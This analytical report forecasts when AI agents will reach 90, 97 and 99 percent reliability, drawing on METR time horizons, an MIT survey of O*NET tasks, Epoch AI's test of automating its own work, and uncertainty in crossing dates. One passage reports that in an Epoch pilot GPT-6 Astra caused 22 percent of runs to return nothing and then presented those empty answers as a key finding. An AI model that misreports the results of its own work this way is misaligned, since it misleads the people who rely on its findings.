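| 90% always succeed, 10% always fail | 90% | 90% | 90% |
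| Every invoice succeeds 97% of the time | 97% | 78% | almost 100% |

The third column gives the share of invoices on which all eight runs are correct. This measure became common through τ-bench, a 2024 test in which an agent handles customers' requests for a simulated shop or airline. τ-bench named it pass^k, for k runs. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved just under half of the tasks on average, and fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks in all eight runs. Those scores are out of date, but the measure is still useful.

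The third column is easy to misread, however. The company processes each invoice only once, so the number of wrong invoices depends on the average. The agent with 15 percent hard invoices scores better in the third column than the one at 97 percent, although it makes more than three times as many mistakes. Repeating the test is useful because it shows which invoices the agent gets wrong. For the agent in the second row, all the failures fall on 150 of the day's 1,000 invoices. If the company can recognise those 150 in advance, it can give them to a clerk and leave the agent with the 850 it always gets right. The company can't do this with the agent in the first row, because its failures aren't confined to a particular group of invoices.

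Running each invoice twice is often enough to tell these agents apart. The two results would differ on 18 percent of invoices for the agent in the first row and on 7 percent for the agent in the second.

Evidence from real agents suggests a mixture, with consistent results on some tasks and varying results on others. On tasks near its 50 percent horizon, the GPT-5 agent described earlier passed every run on about a third and failed every run on another third. METR launches six runs of each task, so if the agent had had a 50 percent chance of passing each run, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks. It is less clear whether the same pattern holds for an agent near 97 percent, since the remaining failures could come from either a few impossible tasks or rare errors on ordinary ones.

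Repeated runs can also make a model look less consistent than it is. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which AI models reviewed papers submitted to a machine learning conference, ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5 percent of papers. If it were equally consistent on every paper, it would need to depart from its usual score in only about 6 percent of reviews to produce that figure. It could instead be perfectly consistent on some papers and vary a lot on others. Either way, the figure doesn't measure whether the scores were any good, because a model can give the same wrong score ten times.

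### From passing a test to acceptable work

A test can have enough tasks, correct answers and several runs per task and still measure the wrong thing. Most tests of agents use a program to decide whether an attempt passed, and a program can check only what its author thought to specify. METR found that success drops substantially when someone judges an agent's work as a whole. For example, code may pass every test and still be badly organised or ignore the project's conventions.

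*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, a 2026 summary, reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. If that share stayed the same, an agent that passed 90 percent of the tests would produce acceptable work 45 percent of the time, and one that passed 97 percent would do so 48.5 percent of the time. Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so a fair comparison would need their rejection rate for human work. Even so, the gap between passing the tests and producing acceptable work could easily be several times as large as the seven points between 90 and 97.

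Epoch AI's study of its own work applies the stricter standard directly. For the October 2026 round, its researchers chose 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

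Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is not a success rate. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output, so the success rate for finished work was zero. The two measures can differ widely even for much better models. If a task has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 54 percent of the time.

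Some of the failures would have been hard for a program to detect. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those empty answers as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but produced a graph too crowded to read easily. Models did better on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

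Hong reports that the November round included newer models and had the same result. Even the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities fell short of the employee standard, so a top position on such an index doesn't show that a model can do a particular employer's work.

This study is much closer to the question of supervised autonomy than an ordinary test, but it has only 11 tasks. If a model fails all of them, the upper 95 percent limit on its true success rate is still 24 percent. The graders also judged work against their own organisation's habits, which another employer might not share.

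The selection of tasks also makes the results somewhat pessimistic. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once a model can do them will keep showing failures on the rest. Removing the chart task also stopped data collection on charts when an employer would want to know whether "usually" means 90 percent of the time or 97.

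## What does the largest study of everyday work tasks project?

Mertens and colleagues at MIT had workers rate AI answers to 6,648 tasks from nearly every kind of job in the United States, compared with 11 tasks in Epoch AI's test of its own work. They project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030. The models they tested succeeded 60 percent of the time, so the projected range is well above anything they measured.

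### How the survey worked

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, which lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 selected the 11,768 in which a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. GPT-5 turned these into specific assignments of about 150 words and checked that each contained all the necessary information and needed only a text answer. The published results cover 6,648 of the tasks, with one or two assignments for each.

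In one five-minute assignment, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write out three bills for a table of five, with different taxes on food and alcohol. Two of the bills share a $6 happy-hour plate of calamari, and one model charged the full $6 on each bill instead of splitting it. At the other end of the scale, a one-week assignment is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

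Each assignment went to five of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them. On the nine-point scale, 1 meant the work would have to be redone from scratch, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's output. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient, without edits. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success. The raters also estimated how long each assignment would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours.

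The researchers discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times, contradictory answers and similar problems. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings. Usually only one person rated each answer. None of the answers came from people, so the survey can't show how often raters would accept a competent colleague's work. That rate could be above or below 97 percent.

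### A straight line in log-odds

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues used only the best models of each quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025. To the logistic curve for task length, they added a straight-line rise in log-odds with the model's release date. The fitted equation is:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(task length in minutes) + 0.411 × (years from January 2023 to release)

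For a 90-minute task, the length term subtracts 0.60. A model released in mid-May 2024 gets 0.56 from its release date, for a total of 0.40, or 60 percent success. A model released in mid-August 2025 gets a total of 0.91, or 71 percent.

The gain of 0.411 a year multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. Making a task ten times as long subtracts 0.308, or about nine months of progress, so a 25-hour task would reach any given success rate only about nine months after a 2.5-hour task. Across all 41 models, the effect of length was even smaller. A tenfold increase lowered success by about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60 percent.

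Around the end of 2024, failure rates were halving every 2.2 years on five-minute tasks and every 2.8 years on 24-hour tasks. The leading models were then failing about a quarter of the five-minute tasks and more than 40 percent of the 24-hour ones. In the equation, the halving times shorten toward 1.7 years as failures become rarer, so a forecaster who holds the halving time at 2.2 years will get later dates than the equation gives.

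Mertens and colleagues also report that the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This describes the same improvement as a halving time of more than two years, although it sounds much faster. Suppose a model's success rate on four-hour tasks rises from 50 to 60 percent, which is about one year's gain. Because the curve of success rate against task length is so flat, the length at which the model succeeds half the time grows 22-fold, from four hours to about 86. On a curve with the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, −1.08 per tenfold increase in length, the same gain would extend it only 2.4-fold, to less than ten hours. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

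Newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length, and the projection extends that pattern. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters did much better than smaller ones on short tasks, but their advantage shrank as tasks got longer.

### What the equation gives for 2030

The projected success rate depends on the standard of quality:

| Standard, without edits | Success across all 41 models | Failure halving time, leading models | Projected success by 2030 |
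|---|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 2.2–2.8 years | 88–97% |
| At least average worker's quality | 49.7% | 2.3–3.1 years | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 3.2–4.5 years | 78–91% |

Failure rates fall more slowly at the two higher standards, so a company that needs better-than-average work should expect to wait longer. Mertens and colleagues describe progress at these standards as even faster, which is true of the doubling times (2.4 and 1.6 months).

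Each range covers tasks of different lengths, and "by 2030" leaves a year of leeway. Putting some lengths into the equation for minimally sufficient work gives:

| Task length | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| 15 minutes | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| 2.75 hours (the median) | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| 125 hours | 89.3% | 92.6% |

The shortest and longest rows are close to the limits of the survey, since only about 1 percent of tasks took less than six minutes and about 1 percent took more than 125 hours. Only the shortest tasks reach 97 percent, and only at the end of the year. An invoice that takes 15 minutes comes close. At the standard of an average worker, no task length within the survey's range reaches 97 percent in 2030. When the researchers extended the trend, they projected near-perfect success at that standard by 2035.

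An earlier version of the study gives some idea of how stable these numbers are. In April 2026, Mertens and colleagues had just over 17,000 ratings of about 3,000 tasks and projected 80 to 95 percent success by 2029. When they revised the study on July 21, they had more than three times as many ratings and moved the projection date to 2030. Most of the increase in the projected range comes from the extra year. Moving the April range forward one year at the rate of improvement estimated in July gives 86 to 97 percent, so the additional data raised the bottom of the range by about two points and left the top unchanged.

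Other estimates changed more. Failure halving times fell from 2.4–3.2 years to 2.2–2.8 years, and the doubling time fell from 3.8 months to 2.7 months. A change in the survey may be part of the reason. Until early February 2026, raters saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and the log-odds of success fell by 0.36 for each tenfold increase in length. After the researchers randomised the order, the log-odds fell by 0.24.

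More ratings of the same models can't show whether the trend will continue. The data on progress cover six quarters, and the projection runs more than four years beyond them. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because more computing power may become too expensive, improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and chips are approaching physical limits. These are reasons to expect slower progress, but the projection will be too pessimistic if models released since August 2025 have improved faster than earlier ones. On METR's software tasks, at least, time horizons kept growing quickly through 2026.

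Mertens and colleagues also warn that a different curve could materially change the projected dates. The one alternative they report, a complementary log-log curve based on the Weibull distribution, gave similar projections. Allowing the slope to change over time also makes little difference. Using that version's coefficients, tasks between six minutes and 125 hours would have success rates of 91 to 95 percent at the start of 2030, compared with 89 to 96 percent in the main version.

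All of these curves can reach 100 percent, but nobody has observed the part of the curve that matters for the projection. Even in summer 2025, the leading models' fitted success rate on five-minute tasks was below 80 percent. If raters would reject 5 percent of answers regardless of quality, perhaps because the assignment was confusing, measured success would level off at 95 percent. The present data would look almost the same with or without that ceiling.

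### Why is the curve so flat?

A company can make an agent more reliable by giving it shorter tasks if its success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets 90 percent of 150-minute tasks right and the company switches it to 15-minute tasks. With METR's data and a slope of −1.08, its success rate would rise to about 96 percent. With the MIT slope, it would rise only to about 92 percent, and the company would have to wait for a better model. The difference may be even larger, because the shared slope that METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6 and other models is about −1.9 in the same units.

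Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference. METR's set includes tasks that take a person only seconds, which models almost always complete, but removing the shortest ones still left a slope of −0.99. Combining very different models or occupations could also flatten the curve. But when the researchers estimated a separate curve for each leading model, nearly all stayed flat, and controlling for occupation made the overall slope even flatter.

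The subject matter doesn't explain it either. The survey has 5,755 ratings for computing and mathematical jobs, and their slope is −0.29, close to the overall figure. If software work inherently produced a steep slope, this group should have shown one.

Errors in the task lengths could explain more of the flatness of the study's curve than Mertens and colleagues allow. Such errors flatten a curve, as they do for METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues simulated how large the errors would have to be to turn METR's slope into theirs, and found a median error of 5.5-fold, which they consider implausible. But the simulation treats the raters' estimates as exact and adds errors to them, although the estimates already contain errors that make the lengths look more spread out than they are.

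Allowing for that, a rough calculation suggests that a median error of about 2.5-fold in the raters' estimates could produce the whole difference. METR reports that 80 percent of its own experts' estimates were within a factor of four, which implies a median error of about twofold. If the survey's raters were equally accurate, the true slope would be around −0.5, about twice as steep as the measured slope but only half as steep as −1.08. That would widen the gap between short and long tasks in the 2030 projection but wouldn't change the average much.

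The limit on answer length probably matters too. Models had to answer in no more than 700 words, and 84 percent of the answers were under 600. A specialist might spend a week on interviews, drafts and budgeting for the leadership programme, but the model only had to write a page or two, much as it did for the restaurant bills. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the word limit, if anything, hurt performance on long tasks and so made the curve steeper. But it could also have made long tasks easier and the curve flatter, by reducing a week's work to a short document with few places to go wrong.

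The METR and MIT tasks were also scored differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. The MIT assignments also had a clear scope and needed no outside context, so scoring is the more likely source of the difference. One wrong line of code can fail an automatic test, while a person may accept a training plan despite a weak paragraph.

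Length seems to matter much more for whether an AI could take over a whole task than for whether it can write an acceptable answer. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had AI models judge whether 18,796 O*NET tasks could be fully delegated. The models considered this most likely for tasks of about 12 minutes. By the published formula, the odds fall by more than two-thirds at 2.75 hours, whereas in the MIT equation the same increase in length lowers the odds of an acceptable answer by only about 30 percent. Long tasks often include a decision or sign-off that needs a person, and one such step prevents full delegation. The delegation results are weaker evidence than ratings of actual work because they are the opinions of AI models, which also estimated the task lengths.

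### Does the slope count dependent steps?

Mertens and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would link the slope to the length of a workflow. Suppose a task contains a number of critical steps, N, and a fatal error at any of them ruins the result. N grows with task length T:

N = N₀ × T^γ

If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If γ is 0.25, it has only 1.8 times as many. A model can get through some number of steps before its first fatal error, and it succeeds if that number is at least N. The number varies from one attempt to the next, and σ measures how widely it varies on a logarithmic scale. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, the result is the straight line in log-odds, with:

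slope = −γ / σ

Under this explanation, a flat curve could mean that longer office tasks have few more dependent steps than shorter ones. A year-end reconciliation, for example, might consist mostly of separate accounts, so an error in one doesn't spoil the others.

Success falls with task length far more slowly than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failure, which is the simplest version of the idea. According to the fitted equation, a leading model in spring 2024 had a success rate of 67 percent on six-minute tasks and 60 percent on hour-long tasks. Under that assumption, if an hour-long task had ten times as many steps, the model would have succeeded on only 0.67¹⁰ of them, or about 2 percent.

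The more general version is hard to test because the slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ, so different pairs of values fit the curve equally well. If steps on the MIT tasks increase in proportion to length, γ is 1 and the flat slope requires σ to be about 3.2. The number of steps a model completes before failing would then vary more than ten-million-fold across the middle half of attempts, and luck alone is unlikely to cause that much variation. If σ is instead the same as for METR's tasks, and steps on METR's tasks increase in proportion to length, then γ is about 0.25 for the MIT tasks.

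Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which makes the slope harder to interpret here, as it does in METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) sets out this problem formally. A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the MIT slope even if every task were a long chain of dependent steps.

Comparing different kinds of work partly tests whether the slope reflects dependent steps. If it does, the slope should be steepest where each part of a job relies on the one before. Engineering fits reasonably well, at −0.34. But the steepest slope is for personal care and service, at −0.39, and the estimate for legal work, 0.07, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The slope for personal care was −0.93 in the April version, so these estimates may still change a lot.

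Mertens and colleagues present the mechanism as one plausible explanation and don't rely on it for their projections. To test it properly, researchers would need to count the dependent steps in a sample of tasks and check whether success falls as that count rises among tasks of equal length. Until someone does this, a company can't use the slope to work out an agent's per-step success rate.

### From written answers to finished work

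For office and administrative work, the category closest to invoice processing, the survey's success rate was 63.9 percent and the slope was only −0.14. But the survey excluded work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. An invoice task in the survey would have included the invoice, the purchase order and the company's rules in the prompt and asked for a written answer. The invoice agent has to find the right purchase order, notice if it is out of date, and enter the payment in the accounting system. If it makes mistakes in those steps, its end-to-end success rate will be lower than expected from the survey.

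The gap can be very large. *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech's announcement of the April results, also cites findings that AI still failed more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray reports that Mertens warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that employers can or should automate today. In practice, the information a task needs may be missing, hard to bring together or subject to regulation.

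The survey also can't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, says the best models produce usable work about two-thirds of the time. He notes that a model could get this average by failing consistently on some tasks or occasionally on all of them.

The two-thirds figure comes from models that are now more than a year old. For a model released in December 2026, the equation gives about 80 percent success on a task of median length. Ratings of such models would be the first real test of the projection. Newer models did much worse in Epoch AI's tests, where none of their outputs met the required standard. If a model had an independent 80 percent chance of success on each of the 11 tasks, it would fail all of them about twice in 100 million tries. The MIT projection therefore can't be applied directly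 to work that requires tools, several stages and an employer's own standard of quality.

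## How long does the step from 90 to 97 percent take?

If the trend in the MIT survey continues, leading models will need about three years to go from 90 to 97 percent on any given kind of task. METR's time horizons imply roughly seven to 21 months. Both estimates start from real measurements and keep the success rate below 100 percent, so a company that wants to know when its agent will get 30 invoices a day wrong instead of 100 has to understand why the estimates differ.

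### A straight line runs out of failures

The equation fitted by Mertens and colleagues estimates that leading models succeeded on 60 percent of tasks that take a person 1.5 hours in mid-May 2024 and 71 percent in mid-August 2025, a gain of 9.2 percentage points a year. If the success rate kept rising in a straight line at this pace, it would reach 90 percent in August 2027, 97 percent nine months later and 100 percent in September 2028.

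The line goes wrong well before it reaches 100 percent. A better model can gain points only by succeeding where earlier models failed, and at 90 percent just a tenth of the attempts are left to gain. In the MIT equation, the pace is:

gain in success rate per year = 0.411 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the current success rate and 0.411 is the yearly gain in log-odds. The formula gives a gain of 8.4 percentage points a year at 71 percent, 3.7 at 90 percent and 1.2 at 97 percent. If the formula is right, the straight line overstates the yearly gain by a factor of more than two at 90 percent and nearly eight at 97 percent.

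The survey can't show whether the straight line or the log-odds curve is right, because halfway between the two dates they differ by less than a quarter of a point, far too little to show up in the ratings. The case against the straight line is that it has to bend somewhere below 100 percent, and the method gives no way to tell where.

### Halving the failures or adding log-odds

Going from 90 to 97 percent reliability means cutting the failure rate from 10 to 3 percent, or 1.74 halvings. If the MIT survey's halving times of 2.19 to 2.76 years stay constant, this will take 3.8 to 4.8 years.

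Fitting a straight line in log-odds to the same data gives a shorter estimate of 3.1 years, because the step is 1.28 in log-odds and the trend rises by 0.411 a year. The two estimates differ because, on the log-odds trend, the failure rate halves faster as failures become rarer. Between 90 and 97 percent, each halving takes about 1.8 years. A forecaster who measured the halving time at 90 percent would estimate about 3.2 years for the whole step, so the choice of method matters much less when the measurement is made there.

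On the log-odds trend, the step from 90 to 97 percent takes 3.1 years for tasks of any length, because length changes only when the step starts. Tasks that take 1.5 hours reach 90 percent in late September 2028, the same month the straight line reaches 100 percent. They reach 97 percent in early November 2031. Fifteen-minute tasks, such as the invoices, reach each rate about seven months earlier.

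The yearly gain of 0.411 is for leading models. Across all 41 models in the survey, the gain is 0.382, which lengthens the step to 3.3 years. The estimate also seems to depend on how careful the raters were. Across all models, the gain is 0.414 among raters who passed all four attention checks and 0.336 among those who failed one. At 0.336, the step would take 3.8 years, but this lower gain may partly reflect noise, because careless ratings blur the difference between good and bad models.

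### Holding the task fixed while the horizon grows

METR publishes how fast its horizons double, but not how fast success rises on a fixed set of tasks. Estimating the second from the first requires counting how many times the 50 percent horizon must double to raise the success rate on tasks of a fixed length from 90 to 97 percent. That number depends on the curve relating success rate to task length.

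Under a constant hazard, the horizon has to grow 3.46-fold, and the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of that:

constant hazard: log₂(3.46) = 1.8 doublings

On the Weibull curve, each doubling achieves less when the shape κ is below 1. With a κ of 0.6:

Weibull: 1.79 / 0.6 = 3.0 doublings

On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.87, each doubling adds 0.87 × 0.693, or 0.60, to the log-odds of success on every task. The step needs 1.28:

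logistic: 1.28 / 0.60 = 2.1 doublings

METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) found the same long-run rate after enlarging its task set, but a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot. The step takes between seven and 21 months with doubling times of four and seven months, but would take only five to nine months with one of 89 days. The exact long-run figure is 196 days, or about six and a half months, which would lower the longest estimate from 21 months to 19.

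The step takes longer if the curve is flatter. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −1.08 from METR's data, which is 0.47 in the units used here. At that slope, the step takes 3.9 doublings, or 16 to 28 months. METR fitted a slope of 0.59 to Claude Opus 4.6 alone, which gives 3.1 doublings, about the same as the Weibull.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, however, suggests that the step might take somewhat fewer than 2.1 doublings. If tasks get hardly any more difficult for an AI between two and 30 minutes, difficulty must rise faster elsewhere than a straight line implies. The leading models' 50 percent horizons are now many hours long, well outside the flat stretch, so each doubling probably represents a larger gain in ability than the average slope implies.

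| Projection method | Data | Assumed pace | Time from 90 to 97 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | MIT survey | 7.9–10 points a year | 8–11 months (not credible) |
| Constant halving of failures | MIT survey | One halving every 2.19–2.76 years | 3.8–4.8 years |
| Straight line in log-odds | MIT survey | 0.411 a year | 3.1 years |
| Growing horizon, logistic curve | MIT survey | 13.8 doublings, 2.7 months each | 3.1 years |
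| Growing horizon, constant hazard | METR tasks | 1.8 doublings, 4–7 months each | 7–13 months |
| Growing horizon, logistic, slope 0.87 | METR tasks | 2.1 doublings, 4–7 months each | 8–15 months |
| Growing horizon, Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR tasks | 3.0 doublings, 4–7 months each | 12–21 months |
| Growing horizon, logistic, slope 0.47 | METR tasks | 3.9 doublings, 4–7 months each | 16–28 months |

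### Why the faster doubling time gives the slower step

The MIT horizon doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's at either pace, and yet the step takes much longer on the MIT data. The reason is that a doubling is worth far less there. The yearly gain in log-odds is the number of doublings in a year multiplied by the log-odds that each one adds:

| | METR, doubling every 7 months | METR, doubling every 4 months | MIT survey |
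|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings per year | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Log-odds added per doubling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.093 |
| Log-odds added per year | 1.03 | 1.81 | 0.41 |

The MIT curve is so flat that going from 90 to 97 percent takes 13.8 doublings of the horizon, an increase of about 14,000 times. If the curve held over that whole range, a model that had just reached 97 percent on 15-minute invoices would also complete 90 percent of tasks that take a person 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. That prediction isn't credible, because about 99 percent of the tasks in the survey take less than 125 hours.

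Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates directly, which also protects the MIT estimate from errors in the raters' time estimates. Those errors may have flattened the curve. If the true slope were −0.5 instead of −0.308, the step would need 8.5 doublings, but each would take 4.4 months, so the total would still be about 3.1 years. The slope cancels out as long as the yearly gain in log-odds stays the same. It does affect the METR estimates, because they combine a doubling time from one analysis with a slope from another.

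The difference in slopes makes the doubling times misleading, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Even after conversion to log-odds, models improve 2.5 to 4.4 times as fast on METR's tasks as on the survey's.

### Which pace fits which work?

METR's tasks represent technical work that a program can score, while the MIT assignments represent written work from many jobs, judged by people who have done that work. Newsroom America points to a likely reason why progress differs. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

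METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, though the horizons themselves differ. This doesn't show that reliability is rising equally fast in those areas. Mertens and colleagues note that METR's work on other domains doesn't report the shape of the curves relating success to task length, and without the slope of those curves, a doubling time can't be converted into a gain in log-odds.

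The estimate depends on the period measured as well as the type of work. The newest model in the survey came out in August 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have since been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the same speed-up applied to the survey's tasks, the step would take about 1.6 years instead of 3.1, with a range of one to 2.4 years. That is a large assumption, because METR looked at only one company and the twofold figure rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. A model's score on that index can rise quickly without the model getting much better at tasks such as splitting a shared dish between two restaurant bills.

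Invoice work contains both kinds of task. Suppose half of the day's 1,000 invoices need only matching and arithmetic, which a program can check, and the other half need some judgement about budget codes or disputed deliveries. The agent starts at 90 percent on both. If the first half improves at METR's slower pace and the second at the MIT pace, the agent reaches 97 percent overall after about two years. It then gets 30 invoices wrong each day, of which about seven are checkable and 23 need judgement. After that, the overall rate can improve only about as fast as the judgement work does. A company that extrapolated from its agent's first year of progress would therefore expect the later gains too soon.

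Starting points normally vary widely, even inside a single organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are changing the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

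None of these is near 90 percent, so the step from 90 to 97 percent is only part of the wait. At METR's slower pace of 1.03 log-odds a year, the training-run checks would reach 97 percent in about two years and the inference coding in nearly four and a half. At the MIT pace, the checks would take about five years and the coding about 11. Inference code is software, which is a reason to favor METR's pace over MIT's, but a success rate of 25 percent at a leading AI company suggests that this work has little in common with METR's self-contained tasks.

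### How have earlier projections done?

Forecasts for 97 or 99 percent reliability are hard to score because METR reports no horizon above 80 percent. Most of the forecasting record therefore covers the 80 percent horizon. The best-known forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which progress keeps accelerating.

In August 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, noted that the previous best was 20 minutes. A commenter replied that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours at the end of 2025, nearly ten times as long, and doubted that any model would get there that year. The doubt was justified, since METR's estimate even for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 70 minutes, or 96 minutes with a slope shared between models.

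Steady exponential growth did better. The rise from 25 to 70 minutes in six months is about one doubling every four months. But METR enlarged its task set during that time, which raised GPT-5's 50 percent horizon by 55 percent. If its 80 percent horizon rose by the same proportion, the doubling time was closer to seven months. Both figures are within the range used above, and neither requires the doubling time to shorten. In METR's own comparison, on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential also fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date.

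A second commenter in tdo's thread checked a forecast of the success rate itself. The best score on the programming test SWE-bench was about 64 percent when *AI 2027* appeared, and the scenario predicted 85 percent by the end of August 2025. The actual score that month was 75 percent, so the gain was about half of what was predicted in percentage points, and 45 percent of it in log-odds.

The estimate for 99 percent rests mostly on arithmetic. The move from 97 to 99 percent adds only two points, but in log-odds it is 1.12, almost as much as the move from 90 to 97. On the MIT trend it takes another 2.7 years, so 1.5-hour tasks would reach 99 percent in the summer of 2034. This fits reasonably well with Mertens and colleagues' own extrapolation to near-perfect success by 2035, which uses the stricter standard of an average worker and can't be checked yet.

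METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at the same pace as those at 50 percent. If so, reliability on a task the agent now completes half the time would reach 99 percent after 6.1 doublings under a constant hazard, 7.6 under the logistic curve or 10.2 under the Weibull. With doubling times of four to seven months, that would take two to six years. The choice of curve affects the estimate more at 99 percent than at 97 percent, and METR's data provide even less evidence about which curve is right.

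The least favourable evidence comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's comparison implies an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolating METR's results to the best models of September 2026 gives nearly 27 hours. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those at either company. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or the METR trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if horizons grow more slowly on real work, the seven-to-21-month range is too optimistic for that work.

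Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Even a modest number of these would distort the comparison considerably. Suppose no agent could complete 15 percent of a company's tasks, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80 percent overall, an agent would have to succeed on 94 percent of the rest. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.87, this cuts the 80 percent horizon to a fifth of its length. That would explain much, but not all, of the gap between internal work and benchmarks. However fast its horizon doubled, an agent at such a company could not reach 97 percent until someone supplied the missing files and rewrote the requests.

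## How uncertain is the date on which a threshold is crossed?

A crossing date depends on how far an agent still has to go and how fast it is improving. In log-odds:

crossing time = (log-odds at the threshold − log-odds now) / gain in log-odds per year

Suppose the invoice agent is 90 percent reliable today and its log-odds of success rise by 0.36 a year, an illustrative trend somewhat slower than the 0.411 that Mertens and colleagues estimated for leading models. Reaching 97 percent requires a gain of 1.28, which takes 3.6 years. But the starting rate and the trend are both estimates, and fairly small errors in them move the date by a year or more.

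### How small errors move the date

| Assumption | Time to reach 97 percent |
|---|---|
| Start at 90 percent, trend of 0.36 a year | 3.6 years |
| Trend 20 percent faster | 3.0 years |
| Trend 20 percent slower | 4.4 years |
| Start at 92 percent | 2.9 years |
| Start at 88 percent | 4.1 years |
| 1 percent of tasks can never succeed | 4.4 years |
| 2 percent of tasks can never succeed | 6.0 years |
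| 3 percent of tasks can never succeed | Never |

The estimated trend could easily be off by 20 percent. In the MIT survey, estimates from more and less careful raters differed by about that much.

The starting rate matters about as much. A company that tests nearly 900 invoices and finds 90 percent of them correct still can't tell whether the true rate is 88 or 92 percent, and that difference moves the projected date by 1.25 years. At 60 percent, an uncertainty of two points either way would move the date by less than six months, because each point is a smaller change in log-odds there.

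A ceiling on the success rate does the most damage. Suppose 2 percent of invoices can never count as successes. To reach 97 percent overall, the agent has to get 99 percent of the other invoices right, compared with about 92 percent now. If c is the highest possible success rate and s is the current one, the agent's log-odds on the invoices it can get right are:

log-odds below a ceiling = ln(s / (c − s))

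If the ceiling c is 98 percent, the distance from 90 to 97 percent grows from 1.28 to 2.15 in log-odds, and the wait from 3.6 years to about six. A forecaster would have trouble anticipating this delay, because when the agent scored 70 percent, the same ceiling lowered its measured log-odds by only 0.07, or about ten weeks of progress.

The wait also depends on what causes the ceiling. If 2 percent of the scans are unreadable, the agent does take six years to reach 97 percent, though the company could shorten that by buying a better scanner. If 2 percent of the answer keys are wrong, the agent's work reaches 97 percent after 2.9 years, but its measured score doesn't reach 97 percent until three years later.

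### Simulating a range of dates

These errors can occur together, so a forecaster needs a distribution of dates. Forecasters usually draw a plausible starting rate, trend and ceiling at random, calculate the crossing date, and repeat this several thousand times.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the starting rate is between 88 and 92 percent, the trend has a standard error of 20 percent, and there is no ceiling. The median crossing time is 3.6 years, and the middle 80 percent of results run from 2.6 to 5.0 years. Now suppose it is equally likely that 0, 1 or 2 percent of the tasks are impossible. The median rises to 4.6 years and the range becomes 3.0 to 7.0 years.

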